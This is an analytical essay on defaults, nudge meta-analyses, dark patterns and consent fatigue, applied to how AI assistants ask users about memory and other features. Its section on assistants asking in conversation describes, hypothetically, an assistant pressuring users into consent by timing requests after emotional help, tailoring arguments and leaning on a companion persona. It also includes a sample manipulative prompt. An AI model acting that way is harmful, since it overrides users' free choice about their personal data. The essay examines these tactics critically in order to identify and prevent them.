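Jachimowicz and colleagues draw on an earlier theory that gives three reasons people stay with a default. The first is endorsement, where people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. The second is ease, because staying takes less effort than switching. The third is endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

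These channels can work together, but how a default fails may depend on which channel it works through. A default that works through endorsement should weaken when people distrust the organisation behind it, and one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found this. Distrust would matter less to someone who keeps the default because the menu is hard to find.

Hardly any of the original studies had measured the three channels: endorsement, endowment and ease. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore trained two people to read each study and rate how strongly its design probably triggered each channel. Each additional point for endorsement or endowment went with a default effect about 0.3 larger (d), although the endowment result became less certain under another statistical method. Ratings for ease had no detectable relationship with the size of the effect.

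Effort may still matter, because the ratings were rough and the studies barely varied how hard it was to switch. Real organisations vary it a great deal. Chileans who didn't want to be organ donors could once tick a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later needed a notarised statement. None of the 58 comparisons tests a change like that. Carroll and colleagues' pension research, in which employees put off a telephone call for months, is better evidence on effort than these ratings.

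Defaults also had larger effects on consumer purchases and probably smaller ones on environmental choices. Behavioral Scientist attributes this to people caring more about the environment and disagreeing about it more. Few people care much which search engine they use, and Google has paid Mozilla and Apple billions of dollars to be the default in their browsers. Anyone can change that setting, but Google probably wouldn't have paid so much if it expected most people to do so.

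Even after Jachimowicz and colleagues took the channels, the subject and other features of the studies into account, most of the variation remained unexplained.

### The dispute over publication bias

Researchers are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one, so an average of published results can be too high. One sign of this publication bias is that the small studies in a meta-analysis show larger effects than the big ones. This happens because results vary more among small studies, so if only the impressive ones are published, their average will be further from the true effect.

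Mertens and colleagues found this pattern in the largest meta-analysis of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options or changing prices much. Nudges include defaults, reminders, simpler letters and comparisons with the neighbours' electricity use. After a correction to the data, the analysis contained 447 results from 212 publications, with an average effect of d = 0.43. The estimate for defaults alone, before the correction, was 0.62. Mertens and colleagues thought the bias was moderate and that nudges worked across many areas of life.

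Two critical replies appeared in the same journal in 2022. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several statistical models of how results go missing, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

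Neither result is an estimate for defaults. Maier and colleagues gave a separate figure for "structure" nudges, a group that includes defaults, changes in effort and changes in the range of options. Their corrected average for this group was 0.12, or 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. Zero was possible in both cases. The evidence for an effect was inconclusive in the first analysis and favoured an effect by about three to one in the second. For nudges that give people information, the evidence was clearly against any average effect.

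Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their pessimism, but they relied on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so this isn't separate evidence. The two teams are also connected, because Goldstein, one of Szaszi's co-authors, wrote the organ donation study with Johnson, who helped write the meta-analysis.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for publication bias. One test found no sign of it. Another suggested, oddly, that eight results with larger than average effects were missing, and adding them back would raise d from 0.68 to 0.80. They speculate that researchers may not bother to report another success for something everyone believes in. They also warn that one of the tests can mislead when studies differ as much as these do. Nobody has shown serious bias in the research on defaults, though it may still exist.

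Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the critics' corrections. It points out that 91% of the results in the database are positive, so an average near zero requires many negative results that researchers obtained but never published. The statistical models produce these missing results because they assume the true effects are symmetric around their average. If most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, the published results would look much the same even if no negative results were missing.

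Replication Index then averages only the positive half of the effects, and gets 0.26 from the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 from one of the models that Szaszi and colleagues used. These averages support nudging less than they seem to, because the positive half of any spread of numbers has a positive average, and a company or legislator planning a nudge doesn't know in advance which half it will fall in. But the argument refutes the claim that nudges never work, which some readers took from the title of Maier and colleagues' reply. Maier and colleagues themselves wrote that some nudges might be effective.

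*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a later and broader synthesis by Hu and colleagues, which combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies but didn't settle the matter. The average effect was 0.27, which stayed above zero under one method of correcting for bias but fell to almost exactly zero under another. The group of nudges that includes defaults had the highest average, 0.40, though it wasn't reliably higher than the others.

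The table converts these estimates into shares, again for a feature that 50% of people would turn on for themselves. The conversion is approximate because some of the studies measured amounts rather than yes-or-no choices.

| Estimate | What it covers | d | Share with the feature on under the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 81% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults, before the data correction | 0.62 | 79% |
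| Mertens and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 71% |
| Maier and colleagues | Structure nudges, corrected for bias | 0.12 to 0.23 | 56% to 61% |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges, corrected for bias | −0.01 to 0.08 | 50% to 54% |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, corrected for bias | 0.04 | 52% |

The gap between 81% and 56% is too wide for these averages to serve as forecasts. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls such averages meaningless because they mix studies that have little in common. That criticism seems right for nudges in general, where one database contains both pension letters and cafeteria portions. It applies less to defaults, which share a mechanism, though they still range from a ticked box on a survey to a national law on organ donation.

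### Trials by governments

Another way to avoid publication bias is to use a set of trials reported in full. The economists DellaVigna and Linos did this with two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for government agencies. The nudges in academic journals raised the share of people doing what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the government trials, which reached more than 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

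We can learn almost nothing about defaults from this comparison, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that defaults are weak. The government teams mostly rewrote letters and sent reminders. Only two of their nudges changed a default, both in a single trial, and DellaVigna and Linos left these out of the main analysis. The comparison does give a reason to distrust any large average that comes only from journals, including 0.68.

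The pension studies are less open to this suspicion. They follow whole workforces through a change that the employer made anyway, and the effects on enrolment are far too big to be flukes of a small sample. Such findings are the firmest part of the research. They show that defaults can move a large share of people when the choice is easy to put off, and this holds on any reading of the publication-bias dispute. But the research doesn't support the idea that a default has a standard strength. In a later review, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude that researchers still can't reliably predict whether a given nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

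### Two seconds to decide

White and colleagues suspected that some of the variation depends on how long people take to decide. They gave 122 people online a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they wanted to donate it to a charity for children with cancer. The default made little difference overall, with 50% donating when donation was the default and 48% when it wasn't. But the donation default increased giving among people who decided in less than 1.6 seconds and reduced it among those who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

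Fast and slow deciders may differ in other ways, so in the next experiment White and colleagues controlled how long people had to decide. With two seconds to answer, 73% donated under the donation default and 31% under the opposite one. With unlimited time, 50% and 57% donated, a difference that could be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with more people, the default had a large effect under the time limit (86% against 32%) and a smaller, uncertain one without it (74% against 57%). A preregistered experiment with a national sample also supported the role of time.

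These results count against relying on defaults, but they may not apply generally. Two seconds is barely enough to read a line and move a mouse, so some people may have kept the default because they ran out of time. The group with no time limit took only about six seconds on average. The new employees in Madrian and Shea's study had far longer, yet the default still held, an exception that White and colleagues list themselves.

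A likely explanation is that everybody in White and colleagues' experiments considered the choice. They read the instructions, and nearly all of them could explain what would happen if they did nothing. An employee who leaves a pension form in a drawer never makes a decision. If so, a default should be weak on a screen that makes people stop and read, and strong in a menu they never open, which is where most assistants put the memory setting.

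Telling people about a default apparently doesn't weaken it. Lemken found that defaults worked about as well when the organisation disclosed what it was doing as when it didn't. A company could say plainly that memory is on and why, and still expect most people to leave it on.

### What happens after people keep the setting

So far, success has been measured by the share of people who end up with the preselected option. But employers and governments used pension defaults so that people would have more money in old age, and for a long time researchers assumed that enrolment would bring this about.

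Automatic enrolment in retirement savings plans is now common. *Nudges and Retirement Saving*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 40% of American private-industry workers take part in plans that use it. A 2022 law requires most new plans to use it, along with automatic escalation, which raises employees' contributions on set dates unless they opt out.

In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) re-examined nine company plans to measure what happened later. James Choi had also worked on the study of the pension form, so this revision comes from inside the field. Many employees left their company, often before they had earned the right to keep all of the employer's contributions, and a large part of the savings came out of the plan when they left. Escalation was also a much weaker default than enrolment. Only 40% of people due for an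 increase took it on the first date, and more opted out afterwards.

Once Choi and colleagues included all this, they found that automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income and automatic escalation by 0.3%. The earlier estimate for enrolment was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports a steeper drop at companies that introduced both features together, where the gap in saving between employees hired before and after the change fell from 3.5% of income to 0.8%.

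These findings are consistent with Madrian and Shea. Automatic enrolment did get people into the plan. But people join only once, and they then have to keep saving through every change of job, when the default has little effect. The escalation figure fits too, because an increase visibly reduces the next pay packet, which gives people a reason to act.

A default's effects can also outlast it. Lemken cites a few studies in which people kept behaving as the default had encouraged after the original conditions returned, perhaps because they had come to like what they were used to. The later effect can therefore be smaller than the share of people who keep a setting suggests, or it can persist after the setting is gone, so researchers need to measure it separately.

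The share of assistant accounts with memory on is like the share of employees in the pension plan. It doesn't measure how often memory changes an answer, or whether people chat for longer because of it. The pension results don't show whether that share would overstate or understate memory's effect, because employees withdraw some of their savings over the years, whereas an assistant stores more about its user.

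### What AI companies could measure

The most useful evidence would come from a company randomly assigning new accounts to opt-in, opt-out or active choice, and reporting how many had the feature on after a day, a month and six months. The difference between the opt-out and opt-in shares would measure the strength of the default. The active-choice group would show what people choose when asked.

Suppose, hypothetically, that memory is on for 95% of people under opt-out and 30% under opt-in, and that 60% say yes when they have to choose. The default then makes a difference of 65 percentage points. At least 35% of the opt-out group have memory on but would have refused it if asked, and at least 30% of the opt-in group have it off but would have accepted it. A company that published only the 95% figure could use it to overstate how many people want memory.

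The company would also need to report how many people had opened the settings page, how many knew that the feature was on, and how often the product had prompted them to change it. Without the last figure, nobody could tell whether people changed the setting because the default was weak or because the product kept prompting them. OpenAI's 70% figure for its health-data setting lacks this information, so we can't tell whether users looked for the setting themselves or tapped a button to stop the permission requests.

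To measure how the default affects behaviour, the company would compare everyone assigned to each default, including those who switched. Comparing people who kept memory on with people who turned it off would mislead, because keen users probably choose differently from occasional ones. The outcomes should include messages per week, days of use and a benefit users would recognise, such as finishing a task with fewer repeated explanations.

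Companies that don't want to run such an experiment could publish figures from changes they have already made. OpenAI, for instance, knows how many people were opening Pulse's morning cards in June 2026 and how many of them set up a daily briefing after Pulse ended.

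## Dark patterns and consent fatigue

A high acceptance rate, such as the 70% that OpenAI reported for its health-data setting, shows what people want only if they noticed the question, understood it and could have said no as easily as yes. Refusing is often harder than accepting. Companies sometimes use dark patterns, which are interface designs that impair or subvert the user's choice, usually to the company's benefit. People can also answer a fair question carelessly because of consent fatigue, the decline in attention to consent requests as people see more of them.

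### Getting a yes from people who would say no

For *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told American adults that a survey had found them unusually concerned about privacy, and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for a data protection plan with a monthly fee after a free trial. None of this was true, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards. Strahilevitz (2022) summarised the results in a presentation with the same title.

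One group had a plain choice between accepting and declining, and 11% accepted. A second group saw a mild dark pattern. The accept button was preselected and marked "Recommended", and the only alternative was "Other options". To refuse, people had to click that and then select "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" on the next screen. This raised acceptance to 26%. In the aggressive version, people who still refused had to get through up to three more screens with countdown timers and then a final attempt to change their minds. Acceptance rose to 42%, or 37% if people who abandoned the survey are counted as refusing.

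The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one didn't, so a company that used the mild version to more than double its acceptances might never receive a complaint.

In a second experiment, with 3,777 people, half the participants also had to say whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes, which signed them up. Only half of those people knew they had accepted.

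Price made little difference. 19.8% accepted at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a gap that could be due to chance. Strahilevitz concludes that design matters much more than price. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, suspect that participants didn't believe they would have to pay.

Zac and colleagues tested dark patterns on a decision that appeared to involve real money. They asked 2,252 people in Britain to review an investment product's website, then invited them to invest at least £10 through a convincing payment page. Turning the reject button pale grey raised acceptance, and the effect persisted through the payment page. Shaming people who refused, or making refusal take longer, worked less well once people had to choose an amount. A memory prompt is free to accept and takes one click, so users don't reach a payment page that might make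 them reconsider.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on who is most susceptible to dark patterns. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with at most a high school diploma, but only from 17.8% to 22% among graduates. Zac and colleagues found no difference in susceptibility by education or income, and only a slightly stronger effect of some designs on older people.

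A third experiment also found that dark patterns affect people across the population. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes how Strahilevitz and colleagues had more than 1,700 Americans sign up for a fake video streaming service and make six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as much as possible. Dark patterns still got many of these people to give up data, whether they were rich or poor, young or old. Advising users to be careful therefore probably won't protect them.

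### Cookie banners

Cookie notices have been tried on a larger scale than any other kind of consent request. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a visitor's browser, and European law requires consent for most of the ones used for tracking. By mid-2018, about 62% of popular European websites displayed a cookie notice.

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed different cookie notices to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. When the notice was a box at the bottom left of the screen, 37.1% of visitors clicked something on it, compared with 2.9% when it was a bar at the top, probably because the box covered the text they had come to read. When visitors had to tick boxes to allow different kinds of cookies, fewer than 0.1% allowed them all.

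*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that acceptance in this experiment rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the boxes were ticked in advance. The second figure can't be a share of all visitors, because no version of the notice got more than 55.3% of them to interact with it. It is presumably a share of the people who clicked something, and many of them may only have wanted to dismiss the notice.

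Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment with a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites 40 people in the United States visited in daily life. Moving "reject all" off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse by clicking through to another page, but 93.1% of their interactions ended on the first page. Of 680 British websites the researchers examined, 12.6% put the "accept all" and "reject all" buttons on the same page.

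Afterwards the participants looked at a chart of their answers. Of the 25 who had neither accepted everything nor refused everything, 11 said the answers didn't match their ideal settings, and another 11 only "somewhat" agreed that they did. Some had feared that the site would break if they refused. These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but this is one of the few studies that asked people whether they had meant what they clicked.

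Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, repeated the test with 563 Americans. The extension passed their choices on to the real websites whenever it could. When a banner had three equal buttons (accept, reject, settings), participants accepted everything in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. Hiding the reject button cut refusals by 9.4 percentage points, from 14%, but raised acceptance by only about 5 points, a much smaller effect than Nouwens and colleagues found. The buttons' colour and order hardly mattered, although a grey button had been effective with the investors in Zac's study. This may be because people have seen so many cookie banners that they no longer need to look for the button they want.

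Farronato and colleagues also hid the accept button behind one extra click, and acceptance fell by 43 points.

The share of people who agree to all cookies can be below 0.1% or above 60%, with no obvious trick in either case. Much of the gap between the German and American studies must come from effort, since agreeing to everything meant ticking several boxes in the German study and took one click in the American one. The studies also differ in other ways, including that the Americans were paid volunteers and most of the German visitors left within ten seconds. Neither number measures how many people want cookies. It would be just as risky to assume that everyone who taps "Yes" on a memory prompt wants memory.

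Dark patterns also appear outside consent banners. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) finds that newer kinds are pervasive, including obstacles to withdrawing consent and designs that use pricing. An assistant could likewise have a fair memory prompt but make the setting to turn memory off hard to find.

### Clicking without reading

Years of cookie banners may have taught people to accept automatically. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment in which most of the 228 participants agreed to every request, whether or not the design pushed them to. A second experiment made the private option the default or made the other option harder to reach, and this shifted people towards privacy. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) warns that if people accept out of habit, acceptance rates become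 a poor measure of a design's effect. In that case, the rates are also a poor guide to what people want.

The effect of repeating consent prompts is hard to measure. Farronato and colleagues showed half their participants a consent banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60, and found no significant difference in their choices. This is evidence against the simple idea that each extra prompt wears people down. But the experiment lasted about a week, and participants had already seen such banners for years. It also recorded which button people pressed, but not whether they were paying attention.

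AI agents provide a more direct measure of consent fatigue, because some of their permission requests have a wrong answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue". According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, which is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval.

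Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That decline is the clearest published sign of fatigue in this area, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random. People who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even early in the session, about five in six testers approved a dangerous command, so repetition explains only part of the problem.

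An automated check can't replace a memory prompt the way it can replace a prompt to approve a command. Software can recognise a command that would delete a database, but only the user can say whether she wants an assistant to remember her divorce.

Repeated requests don't always lead people to consent. iPhone apps that want to track people across other companies' apps and websites have to ask through a short, standard prompt from Apple. Farronato and colleagues cite a consent rate of around 44% as of 2024, from the analytics firm AppsFlyer, so most people don't agree even though they see the same question in app after app.

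Apple's prompt puts the refusal first, and Farronato and colleagues note that its wording discourages sharing. They also suspect that people consider some phone data, such as location, more sensitive than their web browsing. But refusing takes one tap, and the app that wants the data doesn't design the prompt. An AI company asking about memory writes the prompt itself and benefits when users agree.

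### One memory prompt, written twice

A neutral prompt about memory for a new user might read: "Should I remember what you tell me and use it in later chats? This would include things like your job, your family and your health. You can change your choice at any time in Settings." Two buttons of the same size and colour, "Remember" and "Don't remember", appear below the prompt, and the user has to press one.

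A manipulative prompt might read: "Let's make this feel like yours! I'm so much more helpful when I know you." The text appears above a large blue "Continue" button and the words "More options" in small grey type. The table lists the techniques this prompt uses.

| Part of the prompt | Neutral version | Manipulative version | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| What memory does | Names the kinds of information it keeps | Mentions only the benefit | Hidden information |
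| Look of the buttons | Identical | Blue button against grey text | False hierarchy |
| Steps needed to refuse | One | Three, through "More options" and a settings page | Obstruction |
| Wording of the refusal | "Don't remember" | "No, I'll keep repeating myself" | Confirmshaming |
| Closing the window | Not possible without answering | Counts as yes | Default to acceptance |
| Training on chats | A separate question | Included in "Continue" | Bundling |
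| After a refusal | No further prompt | The same prompt every week | Nagging |

Judging by the cookie studies, obstruction would probably do the most damage. Treating a closed window as consent could do nearly as much. In Farronato's experiment, 52.2% of participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. The shaming sentence is the most irritating part of the prompt but may not be the most effective.

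Each element also has a more innocent use. A product team might put details on a second page to keep the first one short, or offer memory again because it has improved. Strahilevitz suggests a test, the symmetry principle, that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Accepting should take as many steps as refusing, and a company that keeps asking people who said no to reconsider should ask people who said yes just as often whether they want to stop. He would allow exceptions for options that few people want. Companies would probably stop asking so often if they also had to interrupt users who were happy with the feature.

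### When the assistant does the asking

An assistant can also ask for permission in conversation. For example, when a user explains her diet for the third time, it might offer to remember it. The experiments above all used fixed screens, so we can only infer the effects of asking this way.

Asking for consent in conversation has real advantages. The assistant can ask when the request is relevant, and the user can ask what it would store, whether her employer could see the data and how to delete it, which she can't do with a banner. She can also tell the assistant to remember her diet but not the illness behind it.

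The same flexibility allows manipulation that a screen can't match. A company could have its assistant ask just after it has helped with something upsetting, when refusing feels ungrateful. It could use what the user has already said to find the argument most likely to persuade her, and answer each objection with another argument. A companion persona makes this worse, because "I'd love to remember this about you" turns a data setting into a favour for a friend. Confirmshaming on a button is crude by comparison. (Companion apps already have manipulative ways of responding when users say goodbye.)

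Dark patterns in an assistant's consent requests would be hard to detect. A regulator can take a screenshot of a consent banner and count the clicks, as Nouwens and colleagues did for hundreds of websites. An assistant may word the request differently for each user, using language no one at the company wrote. People also answer loosely in conversation. A user who says "Sure, whatever" when asked whether the assistant may remember their diet might be consenting, or might just want to get back to the recipe.

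A sensible safeguard would be to let the assistant explain the feature but have the user answer on a fixed screen with standard wording and equally prominent buttons. The payment page in Zac and colleagues' study suggests that a second step gives people a chance to reconsider, at least when the step involves something they care about. Companies could also log the conversation before the screen so that auditors could check it for pressure.

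### Asking less often

Ambrose's complaint that people will click past chatbot warnings also applies to opt-in prompts. If every feature needs permission, users will see more requests and read fewer of them.

Consent fatigue is less worrying for assistants than for websites. Farronato's participants visited 53 sites a week and spent 7.34 seconds on a plain banner, so a banner on every site would take about six and a half minutes a week. At the same reading speed, an assistant that asked once each about memory, proactive messages and a persona would take about 22 seconds. Fatigue is a much stronger objection to repeated requests, such as permission for each use of health data or each command from an agent. Assistants can reduce those requests by asking only about the few decisions that matter and keeping the answer, including a refusal. Anthropic's users did push back on plans, perhaps because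 the plans were worth reading.

Another proposal is to ask for consent when the feature would first be useful, instead of at sign-up. But this timing encourages people to agree. Nouwens and colleagues cite research in which people preferred short-term benefits to long-term privacy even when they knew the consequences, and a user who wants a recipe now may agree to memory that lasts for years. An option to remember information only for the current task would help.

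A third remedy is one setting that covers many services. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) found that researchers in human-computer interaction strongly favour putting cookie choices in the browser, and 62.4% of Farronato's participants preferred a browser setting to separate banners. Farronato and colleagues estimate that the setting would be worth $3.70 more per user per week than the best banner, mainly because it would save time. In a 2026 version of their paper, they estimate that the gain from browser controls would be 150% larger than the gain from banning manipulative designs.

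Their model also favours banners that treat closing the window as acceptance, provided all the options are in plain view, because most people accept anyway. This gives some support for leaving popular features on by default. But the model infers people's preferences mostly from their clicks. Although it corrects for confusion about closing the window and for the effects of the designs, it would still count people who accept out of habit as wanting cookies.

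A shared setting in a phone or an account might signal to each assistant app whether to use memory. It would work only if companies obeyed it, and many websites ignored the Do Not Track signal. A single choice for every app would also suit some people badly. When the cookie banner's design stayed the same, 30.8% of Farronato's participants varied their choices between websites, and they were less willing to accept cookies on adult, political and government sites. A user may well want memory in a coding assistant but not in a companion app, so the shared setting should allow exceptions.

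### A test of the remedies

Researchers have to compare how well people's answers last under each remedy in the experiment. The number of people who say yes can't show which remedy is best, because a dark pattern would get the most acceptances.

A company, or several together, could randomly assign new users to get a memory question at sign-up, the same question when memory would first be useful, or one shared setting for all their assistants. Half the users in each group would also get several unrelated permission requests during the first week, to measure the effect of extra prompts. One of those requests should ask for something almost nobody would want, such as permission to email their chats to a stranger. Like Anthropic's dangerous command, it would show who was still reading, and agreeing to it would have no effect.

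A month later, the researchers would ask everyone whether memory was on, show them examples of what it stores, and ask them to choose again on a neutral screen. The best remedy would leave the fewest people wanting to change their answer, in either direction, without taking much more of their time. Some people will repeat their first answer just to be consistent, but random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups. If 20% reverse their choice under one method and 15% under another, about 900 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

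Outside researchers could run part of this without waiting for the companies. Farronato's browser extension replaced the consent banners on live websites and passed users' answers on to the sites. A similar extension might do the same for the memory settings of assistants that people use in a browser.

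## What happened when video and social media apps changed their defaults

Video and social media companies usually gain when people use their apps more, as AI companies may, so studies of these apps are the closest tests of defaults that encourage more use. The employers in the pension studies wanted their staff to save, so they had no reason to work against the default. Several of the app studies also measured how long people spent on the apps, which the studies of consent prompts didn't.

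### Netflix without autoplay

Netflix's autoplay, which is on by default, starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer stops it. People who want to turn it off have to go to their account settings in a web browser, even if they watch on a television.

*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) studied 76 American adults who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. Half, chosen at random, turned it off for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023, while the others left it on. A browser extension checked that they kept to these settings. Afterwards, participants requested their viewing histories from Netflix and shared them with the researchers, who could then compare viewing during the experiment with the previous six months.

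Compared with the control group, turning autoplay off cut viewing by 21 minutes a day and shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes. These are large effects, since participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. Daily viewing rose in both groups, perhaps because the study made people think about Netflix, but it rose much less without autoplay. The pause between episodes grew by 24 seconds, which was apparently often long enough for someone to decide to stop.

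The study had only 38 people in each group and about two weeks of data, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller or larger. Several participants also said they used Netflix to fall asleep. The viewing history doesn't show whether anyone was awake, so some of the drop in viewing time may be episodes that used to play while people slept.

Participants had to leave the setting alone, so the experiment measured the effect of autoplay itself, which isn't quite the same as the effect of its default. If Netflix turned autoplay off for everyone, some people would turn it back on. About half of the group without autoplay planned to do that after the study, about a third planned to keep it off, and the rest were undecided. If half of all viewers turned it back on, and autoplay affected them as much as it affected others, the average reduction would be closer to 10 minutes a day than 21.

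Before the study, 62% of participants had said they didn't like content playing automatically, though all of them had autoplay on. So keeping the default didn't mean they liked it. But their complaints weren't a perfect guide either, since many participants missed autoplay once it was gone, including one who didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote.

### TikTok's 60-minute limit

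TikTok set a default daily limit of 60 minutes for teenagers, but the television station KEYT reported that those who reach it can enter a passcode and keep using the app.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that in TikTok's own test, its default time limit reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, which was still well past the limit. The result became public by mistake. Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024 and blacked out the confidential parts of the complaint, but reporters found that they could copy and paste the hidden text.

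The complaint alleges that TikTok never wanted a bigger drop in use. The company measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok, but not by time spent on the app. It planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10% (ABC News, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). An executive allegedly approved the tool only on condition that it hardly affected the company's "core metrics" (Manila Bulletin, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, 2024).

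TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes old documents out of context. The plaintiff selected this evidence, and the usage figures lack a sample size or margin of error. But a company has little reason to understate how well its own safety tool works, so the small effect is easier to believe than the complaint's account of TikTok's motives.

TikTok's sister app in China, Douyin, is stricter. The State of New Jersey (2024), which also sued TikTok, alleges that Douyin limits some young users to 40 minutes a day and makes heavy users wait five seconds between videos.

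### Limits that people set for themselves

TikTok set its limit for teenagers who hadn't asked for one, whereas Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested limits that adults chose for themselves. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 Americans with Android phones, who installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, that app closed, and most of them couldn't override the limit immediately.

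Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limit-setting tool for three more weeks. People don't normally pay to have less of something they enjoy, so the most likely explanation is that they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

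In a separate part of the experiment, participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments, and by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended. In the three weeks after that, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

Allcott and his co-authors built a model of addiction from these two results. It combines habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more later, with self-control problems, where she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance. The stock of habit, s, changes with use, x, like this:

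next period's s = ρ × (s + x),

where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value means that habits fade more slowly. When the moment comes to put the phone down, she chooses as if each unit of use were worth an extra amount, γ, that she didn't count when planning. Taking γ away reduces use by about 22 minutes a day at first, which is the effect of the limits. Lower use then leaves a smaller stock of habit, which reduces use again, and so on until it settles 48 minutes a day lower. This is how Allcott and colleagues conclude that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The 22 minutes came from people's phones, but the 31% also depends on the model's assumptions.

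People vary widely around the average. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A single limit for everybody would therefore annoy many people who have no problem and might still be too loose for those who do.

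Participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys guided them in choosing a limit that matched their own ideal. Simply offering the tool would probably have had less effect, since few people use the limits already on their phones, which they can override at once. The study covered only adults. The limits had no clear effect on overall well-being, though participants reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep to their phones.

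### Turning notifications down

The evidence on notifications is thinner, which is a pity, because a notification is exactly what a proactive message from an assistant looks like.

*Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* describes a study of 221 American university students, who reported more inattention and hyperactivity when their phone alerts were on than when they were off. The alerts may not explain the whole difference, because the students had also agreed to keep their phones out of the way when alerts were off. The results also rely on the students' own judgments of their attention.

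*The Effect of Timing and Frequency of Push Notifications* reports a randomised trial in which 77 people used one of three versions of a stress-management app. Those who got daily notifications opened and acted on more of them than those who got occasional ones (d of about 0.4 for both measures). But they opened about the same share of what they received and didn't use the app meaningfully more, which is a reason not to count taps on notifications as extra use. The trial was small and had no group without notifications, so it can't show whether notifications bring people back at all.

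Neither study tested batching, in which a phone holds messages and delivers them together at set times. OpenAI's Pulse worked roughly like this, with one set of cards each morning, so OpenAI may have the best data on whether people prefer batching.

### Instagram Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta began placing all teenage Instagram users in Teen Accounts, which restrict who can contact them and what they see. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* (2024) says that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

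Meta presents the results as a success. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have stayed in the restrictions, which is unsurprising because their settings are locked. A September 2025 update to Meta's *Working With Parents and New Technology to Enroll More Teens* (2025) reports that more than nine in ten active teen accounts remain in the protections against unwanted content. This figure is more informative because it also covers 16- and 17-year-olds, who could generally change the settings themselves. Neither figure is likely to count teenagers who told Instagram they were adults and weren't caught, though Meta uses AI to look for them.

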